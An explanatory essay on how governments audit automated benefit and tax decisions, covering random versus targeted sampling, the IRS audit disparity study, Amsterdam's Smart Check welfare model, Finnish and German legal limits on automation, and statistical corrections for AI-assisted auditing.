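US states already audit unemployment benefits with small random samples. Each state draws cases every week, and independent investigators in that state audit them. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), the ten states with the smallest workloads check 360 payments a year and every other state checks 480. California therefore has the same target as states with a fraction of its population.

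Each state also checks 150 refusals based on the person's past earnings, 150 based on how they left their job, and 150 made for other reasons. In a normal week, a team in one of the larger states receives nine payments and nine refusals to check. Sampling refusals separately matters because an audit of payments can never include someone the agency wrongly turned away.

A specimen report for a fictitious state, ZZ, illustrates the calculations. The investigators found that 11.55% of the earnings refusals were wrong, along with 0.76% of the job-loss refusals and 11.78% of the others. The plain average of the three rates is 8.0%, but weighting each rate by the size of its group gives 8.9%, because the last group makes up more than half of all refusals.

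The 0.76% error rate comes from one wrong refusal among 131. The specimen gives its margin as 1.48 points either way, which would allow an error rate below zero, because the usual formula works badly when errors are this rare. An exact calculation that ignores the weekly weighting puts the rate between about 0.02% and 4.2%.

Miller (2026), in *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025*, reports that 14.9% of unemployment benefit spending in fiscal 2025, or about US$5.6 billion, was improper. The samples behind this national estimate can also help agencies decide what to fix, because investigators record the cause of each error and whether the claimant, the employer or the agency was responsible.

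States also check samples of food benefit cases under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, at 10.62% for fiscal 2025. It had reported 10.93% for the previous year and noted that the figure does not measure fraud (USDA, 2025).

From October 2027, a state with a measured error rate of 6% or more must in most cases pay 5%, 10% or 15% of its food benefits itself. Reaching 6% would cost a state that distributes US$1 billion in benefits at least US$50 million.

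Chance can decide which side of the line a state falls on. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, warns that the rates can fluctuate significantly. If a state with a true rate of 6% checks 1,000 cases, the sample could easily give a result anywhere from 4.5% to 7.5%, counting cases instead of dollars. States can choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates for the first year of payments, according to the trade publication Grocery Dive, which gives them some protection against one unlucky sample.

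The penalty also gives states a reason to treat doubtful cases as correct, since they lose money by finding mistakes. This makes the audit less useful for its original purpose of learning about those mistakes. Federal staff would need to recheck some cases without knowing what the state had concluded.

### Germany's random checks were too shallow

Under section 88(5) of the German tax code, tax authorities may use software to select tax returns for review only if they also select a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine comprehensively. Officials must also review the cases the software selects, be able to select others themselves, and regularly test whether the system is meeting its aims.

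*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the audit court of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, examined how tax offices carried out the duty. A computer filter checks each income tax return for risks, such as a large change from the previous year. If it finds none, the software can issue the tax bill without an official reading the return. Otherwise, it prompts an official, who normally deals only with the prompts. Officials are supposed to check everything in randomly selected returns.

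The court studied 488 randomly selected tax assessments and found that officials had handled 293 of them (60%) poorly. They had checked these returns no more thoroughly than the others. They took steps to establish the facts in only one case in five, and skipped simple checks, such as verifying the distance a taxpayer claimed to travel to work, even when the claim looked doubtful.

The 60% includes cases in which officials had not investigated enough, so it is not the share of tax bills that were wrong. The court calculated that officials had set taxes too low by a net €175,000. It also found that almost 40% of the cases it examined contained wrongly recorded data, so the filter sometimes used figures that the taxpayer had not reported.

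Working groups from the federal and state governments used results from randomly selected cases to decide how to change the filter. If officials miss a type of error in those cases, the groups may conclude that it is rare and set the filter to ignore it.

A larger sample would not have solved this problem. The state makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so its 2% random quota would amount to about 26,000. A sample that large has very little chance error, but it cannot reveal mistakes that officials do not look for. For measuring errors, 600 thorough checks would be better than 26,000 shallow ones. The larger quota is also meant to deter cheating by giving every taxpayer a realistic chance of a full check.

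The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them, and that they had since begun correcting more returns. It had also cut the random quota from 3% to 2%, the level in other states. The court wanted precise instructions telling officials to request documents, ignore minimum amounts and record their reasoning. It also wanted managers to sign off the random cases.

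Bavaria had the same problem. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a follow-up by the Bavarian audit court (ORH), records that the finance ministry rejected special quality teams for random cases because there was no evidence from across the states that they helped. The court pointed out that this evidence could not exist, because only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams. The ministry later raised the subject at training sessions and a managers' meeting, and the court accepted that it had largely dealt with the concerns. Neither the ministry nor the court reported measuring whether the checks had improved.

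### What targeted review finds and misses

In a risk-targeted review, officials check the cases that a rule or model ranks as most suspect, which can save a lot of effort. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) argues that asking everyone who wants a Universal Credit advance to prove every detail first would be inefficient and add steps for honest claimants.

Suppose the agency with 20,000 weekly decisions has a model that flags 1,000 of them as high-risk, and 30% of those are wrong. If the ten officers choose their 600 cases from this group, they see about 180 errors instead of 60. With the same mediocre accuracy as before, they correct 90 errors and introduce 21 new ones, for a net reduction of 69 wrong decisions instead of three. This is a large improvement, although 1,931 wrong decisions remain.

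But the 30% error rate applies only to the cases the model selected, so the officers learn nothing about the other 19,000 decisions, where the rate could be 1% or 20%.

Targeted Case Review shows how hard it is to judge a programme by how many errors it finds. According to the National Audit Office, 20% of the claims that agents reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. DWP had assumed a rate of around 30%, which the audit office had called conservative, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's article *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. Yet DWP estimated that the reviews had saved £581 million over three years, 11% more than planned, which can happen when the errors found are large.

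To know whether 20% is a good result, the department would need to compare it with the share of randomly chosen claims that contain errors. It estimated that 9.7% of Universal Credit spending that year was overpaid, but that figure is a share of money rather than of claims. A claim that is wrong by £5 counts as a full error in the 20% but barely affects the 9.7%.

### How selection reinforces itself

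A model trained only on targeted reviews can rate some cases as riskier just because the agency checked similar cases more often in the past. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 claims and a 10% error rate. After a well-known fraud case in North, officials carry out all 600 of their checks there. They find 60 errors in North and none in South.

If the agency trains a model on these results and treats unchecked claims as correct, North appears to have an error rate of 0.6% and South a rate of zero. The model therefore ranks claims from North as riskier, officials check North again, and the next set of training data shows the same pattern. The data would not reveal a doubling of the error rate in South.

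Leaving the unchecked claims out of the training data avoids the false zero, but the agency still knows nothing about South. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an agency has answers only for the cases it chose to check.

Some of the audit results used to train a model may be wrong. When the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits someone by post and receives no reply by the deadline, it generally disallows the item it asked about. A model trained on such results could learn to predict who doesn't answer letters. The Dutch childcare benefit model had the same weakness.

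A model with good data can still concentrate checks on one group because of what the agency designs it to find. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million US tax returns for 2014. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not record race or use it to select returns.

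The researchers also had to infer race. They used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to calculate the probability that the person was Black, then estimated the disparity with two methods. The result is a range because one method was likely to understate the disparity and the other to overstate it. They tested these assumptions on about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina's voter register, where most people had stated their race.

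Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low- and middle-income workers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. They were also more likely to be audited than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

To find out why, the researchers needed to know what audits would have found among people the IRS had not selected. They used nearly 72,000 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random and examined almost line by line. These research audits made up only about 2% of all audits in the main year of the study. The researchers could use the results to test other ways of choosing returns.

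In simulations, a model selected Black claimants more often than other claimants when it was set to find wrongly claimed credits, but less often when it was set to find the largest total of unreported tax. The people with the largest unreported amounts had hidden business income, which made them appear poor enough for the credit, and most of them were not Black. The IRS had said publicly that its main programme for these audits focused on wrongly claimed credits, a narrower target than all unpaid tax.

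The alternative would detect more unpaid tax from the same number of audits, but each audit would take more staff time, because business accounts take longer to check than a child's address. An agency with fixed staff hours would therefore do fewer audits and gain less than in the simulation. The real selection formula is secret, so the simulations can identify a likely cause but can't reproduce exactly what the IRS did.

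The head of the IRS, Daniel Werfel, later confirmed the disparity and promised changes before the next filing season, according to CSSP, a US social policy organisation. Without the random audits, the IRS could have defended its selection by citing the errors it found among the people it audited.

### Combining random and targeted checks

An audit team can target risky cases and still measure the overall error rate if every case has some chance of selection and the team records that chance. Suppose the ten officers check 400 of the 1,000 high-risk cases and 200 of the other 19,000, choosing at random within each group. Each high-risk case then has a 40% chance of selection, and each other case about 1.05%.

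The officers then weight each error by one divided by the case's chance of selection. An error in the high-risk group represents 2.5 wrong decisions, and an error in the other group represents 95. If the officers find 120 errors among the high-risk cases and 18 among the rest, the estimated total is 120 × 2.5 + 18 × 95, or 2,010, which is about 10% of the 20,000 decisions. Without the weights, the estimated error rate would be 138 ÷ 600, or 23%.

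| 600 checks a week | All random | Mixed | All high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk cases checked | About 30 | 400 | 600 |
| Other cases checked | About 570 | 200 | 0 |
| Errors in the checked cases | About 60 | About 138 | About 180 |
| Margin on the overall error rate | ±2.4 points | ±3.8 points | Cannot be estimated |

The mixed plan finds more than three-quarters of the errors that full targeting would, and it gives a usable estimate for the whole agency. It also keeps future checks from depending entirely on what past checks found. The 200 random checks can uncover a new kind of error that the model ranks as low risk, and the agency can then retrain the model using the same weights.

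The best split between random and high-risk checks depends on how much the agency already knows. When a system is new, or the law or software has changed, most checks should be random because nobody yet knows which cases are risky. Once several samples have given similar results, the team can spend more of its time on high-risk cases, but it should always check some cases at random.

The weights are valid only if officers check the cases they draw. If an officer replaces a complicated file with an easier one, or drops people who do not reply, the recorded chances of selection are wrong. A very small random share also makes the estimate unstable. If the officers checked only 20 of the other 19,000 cases, each error they found would represent 950 decisions, so one unlucky draw could change the estimate by almost five percentage points.

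Random checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In this example, about 90% of the people in a random sample received correct decisions. An agency should keep paying people during the check and use the records it already holds before asking them for more.

### Britain's test of a model for choosing reviews

DWP is testing an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions and that critics are worried about bias, transparency and stress for claimants. Being selected affects claimants even if their claim is correct, because they have to produce evidence and attend an interview. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 people who had been through a review, and they expect millions of claimants to face one in the coming years (*Fraud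 and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, 2026).

A month earlier, an MP had asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the results differed between groups. The department replied that it did not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). This reply is consistent with the test, since a case review is not formally a fraud investigation, but it gave the MP no figures. The same questions apply to a model that selects people for review.

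The answers would be much more useful with a random comparison group. DWP could have agents check 1,000 claims chosen by the model, 1,000 chosen by its existing methods and 1,000 drawn at random, without telling them how each claim was chosen. If 25% of the model's claims and 20% of the random ones were wrong, the model's advantage would be five percentage points, plus or minus about 3.7. The department could also compare the amounts of money, the underpayments found and, for each group of people, the share of correct claims that the model had selected.

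Staff shortages are a weak reason to leave out the random group. DWP's contractor had about 2,600 agents reviewing claims. At their 2024–25 pace, they could check 1,000 random claims in less than half a working day.

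## Which safeguards work when most decisions go unchecked?

An agency that cannot review most of its decisions can still protect people by catching faults before launch, or by limiting the harm a fault does before officials find it. It can test its software against the statute, bar the software from refusing claims, and ask questions before it stops anyone's payments. It can also monitor appeals for signs of a fault that everyone missed. These safeguards usually fail because the agency has too few staff for the work left to them, or because nobody acts on a warning.

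### Software that approves but does not refuse

Under asymmetric automation, software approves claims that meet every condition and passes the rest to an official. The Finnish Immigration Service's *Automated decision* describes such a system, which applies fixed rules to some student residence permits, citizenship applications and other cases. The applicant pays the fee and proves her identity, and the system or a specialist checks whether she meets the requirements. If she does, the software approves the application immediately, but a specialist takes over if something is missing or unclear.

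A wrongful approval usually costs the state money, while a wrongful refusal can leave someone with no income. Finland's Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003) reflects this difference. An agency may automate a decision about a person only if that person can have it reviewed free of charge, unless the decision grants their claim and affects nobody else. Agencies can still automate refusals, and the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* explains how to seek a review of one.

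Brazil's experience gives some support for letting only officials issue refusals, because many of the automated refusals that auditors examined there involved conflicting information that an official could have asked about. But Brazilian staff also got many of their own refusals wrong, so passing a case to an official helps only if the official asks about the conflicting information.

The arrangement also needs enough officials. If software approves 95% of 20,000 weekly applications, officials must review the remaining 1,000. At half an hour each, ten officers can review only 600, so the backlog would grow by 400 a week. The people waiting would be those with unusual or incomplete records. Managers would then be tempted to loosen the approval rules or let the software refuse claims after all.

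Easy approvals can hurt claimants too if the agency later asks for the money back. Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and faced ruinous debts when officials checked their claims afterwards. The rule against automated refusals therefore has to cover later decisions to stop or reclaim a benefit. The agency also needs to audit a random sample of approved claims, because no official has read them.

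### Decisions that the law leaves to judgement

Germany allows agencies to fully automate a decision only when the law tells officials exactly what to do. Section 35a of its administrative procedure act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, available on the legal website lexmea) requires that a legal provision permit the automation and that the law leave neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do, such as whether to impose a penalty, while a margin of assessment is room to judge whether a vague condition applies.

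Finland adopted a similar rule in 2023. An agency may automate a decision if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. A caseworker could decide whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline, for example, and software could then calculate the payment. The rule does not allow software to decide objections.

The Finnish law also requires software to follow rules that people wrote in advance. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen explain in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (2025) that this excludes machine learning from fully automated decisions, although agencies may use it to assist staff. They say the German law allows systems that learn from data, which makes the results harder to predict.

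The weakness of both laws is that discretion is hard to recognise. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that it is almost impossible to separate discretionary decisions from those that only involve interpreting open wording. Programmers settle many such questions when they write the code. South Africa's relief grant had a fixed income limit of R624, but someone still had to decide whether a brother's contribution to a funeral counted as income. The High Court later held that it did not.

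Galetta and Hofmann would rather ask how far automation helps an agency do its job better. That question is sensible for managers but gives a court little to enforce. A ban on automating discretionary decisions at least settles the clear cases. If Australia had had such a ban, its automatic benefit cancellations would have become plainly unlawful when the 2022 amendment changed "must" to "may", although someone would still have had to notice the amendment.

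Finland's limits on automated decisions apply only when no person reviews and approves the decision, so an agency can avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. Galetta and Hofmann warn about officials who give final approval to a result they have no practical way of checking.

### Testing software against the statute

To test software against the law, lawyers invent cases and work out the right answer to each from the statute rather than the agency's manual. Testers then run the cases through the software and investigate every answer that differs from the lawyers'. A single case about someone who worked for half the year and then claimed benefits would have exposed Robodebt's fault.

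Good test cases focus on the points where a rule's outcome changes. For an income limit of R624, testers would try R623, R624 and R625, and then the same sums made up of wages, gifts and transfers between relatives. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Lawyers have to choose the ones most likely to matter, and they should add a new case whenever a court or an auditor finds an error.

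Suppose lawyers write 200 test cases and spend two hours on each. Those 400 hours of work would take ten officers less than a week and a half, and the agency could rerun the cases overnight after each change.

Finland's *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023) requires agencies to document their software's rules clearly enough to show that the rules are lawful. The documents must explain how the agency prevents discrimination, establishes the facts and gives reasons. A named person must check that the content is lawful and approve it. Before launch, and whenever the automated procedure changes, the agency must confirm that the procedure matches the documents.

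The agency must also publish a formal decision to start using the system. Agencies that already had automated systems had 18 months to adopt such a decision and could not continue using the systems without one. This is a stronger incentive to comply than Australia's employment department had, since it ran its system for more than three years without the safeguards framework that parliament had ordered.

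Mäntylä and colleagues trace much of the Finnish law to a dispute over who is responsible for automated decisions. The constitution makes civil servants individually liable for their official acts. The tax administration had assigned all liability for its automated decisions to "process owners", and the Parliamentary Ombudsman found this too indirect. Agencies must now record who performs each task, and public employees who do this work but are not civil servants carry similar criminal liability.

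The testing duty requires the agency to check the procedure only when the procedure changes, but a new statute can make unchanged software unlawful, as happened in Australia. A general duty to monitor whether decisions are correct might catch this, but it would be safer to require lawyers to update the test cases, and the agency to rerun them, whenever parliament amends a law.

Tests also repeat the lawyers' mistakes, and they cannot detect a false entry in a registry. They are little help in checking a risk score, because no statute sets the score a person should have. An agency has to check those scores by comparing the model's predictions with what officials find.

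### Limiting the volume and deciding when to stop

A volume cap limits how many people an agency investigates or penalises to the number its staff can treat properly. The cap has to allow for the work that follows a decision. Suppose an enquiry takes an hour, and 30% of people contest the result, which takes another two hours. Each enquiry then needs 1.6 hours on average, so ten officers with a combined 300 hours a week can open about 187. If they opened 300, they would have no time for the 180 hours of objections that followed.

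When HMRC restarted its child benefit checks in 2026, it capped them, starting at 50 cases a week. The Dutch childcare benefit office also matched the number of reviews to its staff, but those reviews ruined families because officials applied a harsh rule. A cap limits how many people a bad process reaches without improving the process, and officials can easily raise it when a savings target is at risk.

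A stopping rule states in advance what result will end or pause a scheme. For example, an agency that expects 60% of its enquiries to find an ineligible claim could agree to stop opening new enquiries if fewer than half of the first 200 do. If the true rate is 60%, the rule has only about a 0.2% chance of halting the scheme. If the true rate is 40%, the chance is more than 99%.

The rule works only if results arrive before most of the harm is done. If the agency opened 2,000 enquiries a week and each took six weeks to answer, it would open 12,000 before the first results arrived. With a cap of 100 a week, it would open 600. The 2023 Finnish act requires agencies to correct errors without delay, but it sets no error rate at which they must switch a system off, so the people who run the system decide when to do so.

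### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a welfare model, more carefully than most governments do, and abandoned it after a short pilot. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer people and find more errors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

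Smart Check was a machine-learning model that let staff see how each characteristic affected the score. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for investigation.

Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

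| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of correct applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality on the first three measures and Dutch nationals on the last. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

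The city reweighted the training data. Applications that had needed investigation counted for more if they came from people with a Western nationality and for less if they came from others. For applications that had not needed investigation, the city did the reverse. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a different model. Reweighting helped the model recognise cases in groups where they were rare, but made it miss more in groups where they were common.

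The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but a council of benefit recipients and advocates wrote in March 2022 that the experiment should end, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, and the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. The city required the model to treat groups fairly and outperform caseworkers, and it did neither. It increased the number of investigations and was hardly better at choosing them. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The first model had been more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals and men.

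Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have been easy, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 2.2-point gap would have a margin of error of about three points either way.

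The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced that review, which left the city without a direct comparison.

Staff wanted to keep testing for about another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. By then the city had spent roughly €535,000. Agreeing on a numerical limit in advance could settle such a disagreement before people have years of work to defend.

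The earlier tests had not predicted these results. Before the pilot, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did and selected cases better. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry still included both claims two years after the pilot. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. That is a good reason to keep a first trial small and, as Amsterdam planned, to have someone check each flag before opening a full investigation.

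When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. A stopping rule should therefore specify what will replace the system and require the same tests of the replacement.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. If that model wrongly identified someone, they would receive an unnecessary letter.

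### Asking first or suspending first

When records suggest that someone is ineligible, an agency can stop the payment at once or keep paying while it checks. Suppose it opens 1,000 enquiries into monthly payments of £100 each, and 40% of the recipients turn out to be ineligible. Giving everyone a month's notice would cost £40,000 in undue payments, while stopping all the payments at once would withhold £60,000 from eligible people that month.

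If a pound matters equally in both cases, suspending first makes sense only when more than half of the people are ineligible. But losing £100 for a month can mean missed rent for a family, while the same sum hardly affects a national budget. Let *w* be how many times worse it is to withhold a pound from an eligible family than to pay a pound unduly. Suspending first is then justified only if the ineligible share is above:

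*w* ÷ (1 + *w*)

With *w* = 3, the agency would need to be right about more than 75% of the people. HMRC's child benefit pilot, which suspended payments first, was right about 61%.

The agency can later repay eligible families whose payments it withheld and recover some of the money it paid to ineligible ones, though recovery takes staff time and creates debts. A long enquiry makes it more costly either to suspend payments or to continue them. Immediate suspension is easier to justify in cases of organised fraud, where the evidence may be strong and the money may disappear within a month.

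A notice letter does not protect people who never receive it, and many people under Robodebt never received theirs. An agency should try another way of reaching people who do not reply, and count them separately from people it has shown to be ineligible.

The same choice comes up when someone contests a decision. The Finnish procedure act allows, but does not require, the agency to suspend a decision while it reviews an objection. Automatic suspension would better protect people whose income the decision stops, but it would also encourage some ineligible people to object to delay the outcome.

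### Appeals as an alarm

Appeals can reveal a systemic error even if officials read very few files. Suppose an agency makes 20,000 decisions a week, and 200 are normally reversed. A new fault then makes 5% of decisions wrong, affecting 1,000 people a week. If one in five of them appeals successfully, reversals double to 400. Random variation would leave the total between about 172 and 228 in most ordinary weeks, so a rise to 400 would clearly indicate a problem.

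If only one victim in 50 gets a decision reversed, weekly reversals rise from 200 to 220, which looks like an ordinary week. The agency could still find the fault by adding up the figures over 13 weeks, which would show about 2,860 reversals instead of 2,600, but by then the fault would have harmed 13,000 people. Sorting reversals by rule would reveal the fault much faster. If the faulty rule normally leads to five reversals a week, a jump to 25 stands out immediately.

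Reversals also arrive late. If a review takes 12 weeks, the fault will affect another 12,000 people before the first successful challenge. The agency should therefore count requests for review as they come in. Requests are a less precise signal, since people also contest correct decisions, but they can reveal faults that reversals miss. For example, if reviewers apply the same mistaken rule as the software, requests will rise while reversals stay flat.

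Oversight that relies on complaints depends on people who may not know that anything is wrong. Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko, the Finnish researchers featured in India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, warn that digital government turns citizens into its quality controllers. Someone who cannot tell how software reached a decision may not know when to complain, and people tend to assume that computers are right. They examined the statements submitted while Finland was drafting its 2023 law and found that citizens' views were largely absent.

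A low number of appeals is most worrying where decisions are hard to understand or appealing is difficult, as it was for Dutch parents. An agency can test whether appeals reveal errors reliably by checking the decisions of a random sample of people who did not appeal. Finnish law makes appealing a little easier by requiring agencies to tell people, in each automated decision, that software made it and where to find the agency's published launch decision.

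Even a clear warning is useless if the agency ignores rulings against it, as Australia's Human Services department did when it corrected individual Robodebt debts but kept averaging other people's income. A better rule would set a deadline after each ruling against the agency's method, by which the agency must either appeal or stop using the method and look for everyone in the same position. The figures would also go to an auditor or ombudsman, who has no savings target to protect.

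Finnish agencies already have the power to look for wrong decisions that nobody appealed. They can reopen a decision on their own initiative within five years if they clearly misapplied the law, and they generally need the person's consent to make the result worse. But the act says only that an agency "may" correct such a decision, so people who never appealed still depend on its willingness to look for them.

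## How much human checking can AI replace in an audit?

An AI auditor can read every decision an agency makes, but if it is no more accurate than the system it audits, it can at best halve the number of human checks needed to measure the error rate. A much more accurate auditor can save more. AI-assisted auditing means using an AI system to check decisions, select cases for human checking, or compare software with the law. Several American states are using or plan to use AI to check decisions and select cases, but they have published little about how often their tools are right.

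### Reading every case

Michigan's health and human services department uses a tool called MiCARA to review food benefit cases before staff approve them. The tool combines AI with fixed rules to flag possible errors, and an official remains responsible for each decision, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (States Newsroom, 2026) reports that the tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform and that the department wants to scan every case with it.

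In March 2026 the department's chief operating officer told state senators that the tool had completed 17,500 reviews in three months and caught more than US$150,000 in potential payment errors. Blake links that sum to all 17,500 reviews, which would be less than US$9 per review. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) quotes the officer's testimony more fully and links the sum to about 1,500 reviews, or about US$100 per review.

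Both figures count potential errors, and the state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case. In July the civil rights group ACLU of Michigan (2026) requested records about the decision to adopt the tool. One of its lawyers told Michigan Public that he wanted evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language.

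Michigan wants to lower its federal error rate to avoid paying part of the cost of food benefits. That rate doesn't count eligible people whom the state wrongly refuses, so the state could avoid that cost without finding any of those refusals.

Simple rules can do some of the checking in an audit. Pennsylvania's SNAP Case Checker gives supervisors a daily list of common faults, such as missing signatures and miscalculated wages. Times Observer's *State unveils system to reduce SNAP error rates* (2025) reports that staff used a pilot version to pick out more than 1,000 cases for another look.

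### Choosing cases for people

Nevada spent about US$1 million on software from the company SAS that gives food benefit cases a risk score, so that staff can start with the most suspect. SAS says the software helped staff find US$130,000 in overpayments a month in its first two months. If that continued and the state recovered all the money, the software would pay for itself in about eight months. But SAS has an interest in the result, and the figure doesn't show how many cases staff had to check or what they would have found without the software. Nevada says it has not wrongly denied or delayed anyone's benefits because of the software.

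Other states are buying AI systems before such questions are answered. West Virginia has paid nearly US$900,000 for the same software and expects it to be fully working by early 2027, and Florida's legislature has approved US$4 million for machine learning. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the systems states are buying as untested.

In a more careful study of an older risk assessment tool, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service compared the change in Minnesota's error rate after the state introduced the tool with the change in a control group over the same period. The data, from 2014 to 2019, suggest that the tool modestly reduced errors, but the study may have had too little data to be sure.

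### National audit offices

Audit offices mostly examine institutions rather than individual claims. The National Audit Office of Lithuania uses a system called Finauto to evaluate an institution's financial data in 15 minutes, which used to take an auditor four to eight hours. The office expects to save at least 2,000 hours a year, roughly the work of one full-time auditor, according to its *Robotic auditing already in Lithuania*. This saving is useful, but these figures don't measure how many errors the system finds or misses.

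Elsewhere, audit offices mainly have plans and pilots. The Bulgarian National Audit Office's *The BNAO Introduces Artificial Intelligence in Public Procurement Audits* announces a pilot assistant for checking public contracts. India's auditor general is still developing a language-model platform, according to News Arena's *CAG taps AI, machine learning to improve public auditing quality* (2026). Australia's national audit office, ANAO, lists only three everyday programs with AI features, for searching documents, filling in forms and general office work. The OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, which consulted 15 audit institutions, found that adoption was at an early stage and that there was a gap between pilots and routine use.

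### Comparing software with the law

An AI system that compared an agency's rules with the statute could find a fault like Robodebt's income averaging without reading individual cases. A lawyer could then confirm the finding in a few hours.

*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tested part of this on US tax law. A language model translated the statute into Prolog, a logic programming language, and the researchers used the Prolog rules to look for contradictions within the statute. They concluded that the language model helped with translation but that reliable detection needed the logic program. To audit an agency, someone would also have to translate the agency's own rules and compare them with the statute.

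Translation is difficult because statutes contain exceptions to their exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading language models can fail on such chains of exceptions. The paper promotes an alternative system that the company Aethis is piloting in British immigration cases, so its backers have a commercial interest in that finding.

Lawyers' test cases can show whether legal rules have been translated into code correctly. Mlang, a human-built version of the French tax rules, passed all 476 usable tests that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018, according to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026). But the paper notes that earlier checks of this kind relied on references such as the administration's own code or a calculator. If the agency has misread the law, its tests may contain the same mistake. The paper instead checks coded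 rules on the status of small Korean businesses against independent records.

Governments could make the comparison easier by publishing laws as code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes programmes in New Zealand, Denmark, France and Australia, but most of this work is still at the pilot stage.

### Correcting the AI's error rate

Suppose an AI auditor reads all 20,000 of an agency's weekly decisions and flags 12% as wrong. The agency cannot report 12% as its error rate, because some of the flags are wrongful and the AI also misses errors. Prediction-powered inference corrects the figure using a small random sample that people have checked. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it from methods that survey statisticians had long used. The estimate is:

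error rate = AI's rate over all cases + average of (human result − AI result) in the sample

Each result is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one. Suppose ten officers check 600 cases and find 60 errors, or 10%. The AI flagged 72 of the same cases, or 12%, and disagreed with the officers on 36, or 6%, so it wrongly flagged 24 correct decisions and missed 12 errors. The officers' results minus the AI's average (12 − 24) ÷ 600, or −2 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 12% − 2%, or 10%.

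The AI reduces the effect of an unlucky sample. In this case, the estimate stayed at the 10% the officers had already found. If the AI had flagged 13% of all cases but only 12% of those in the sample, the officers would probably have drawn too few wrong decisions, and the estimate would have risen to 11%.

The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*V*₁/*n* + *V*₂/*N*)

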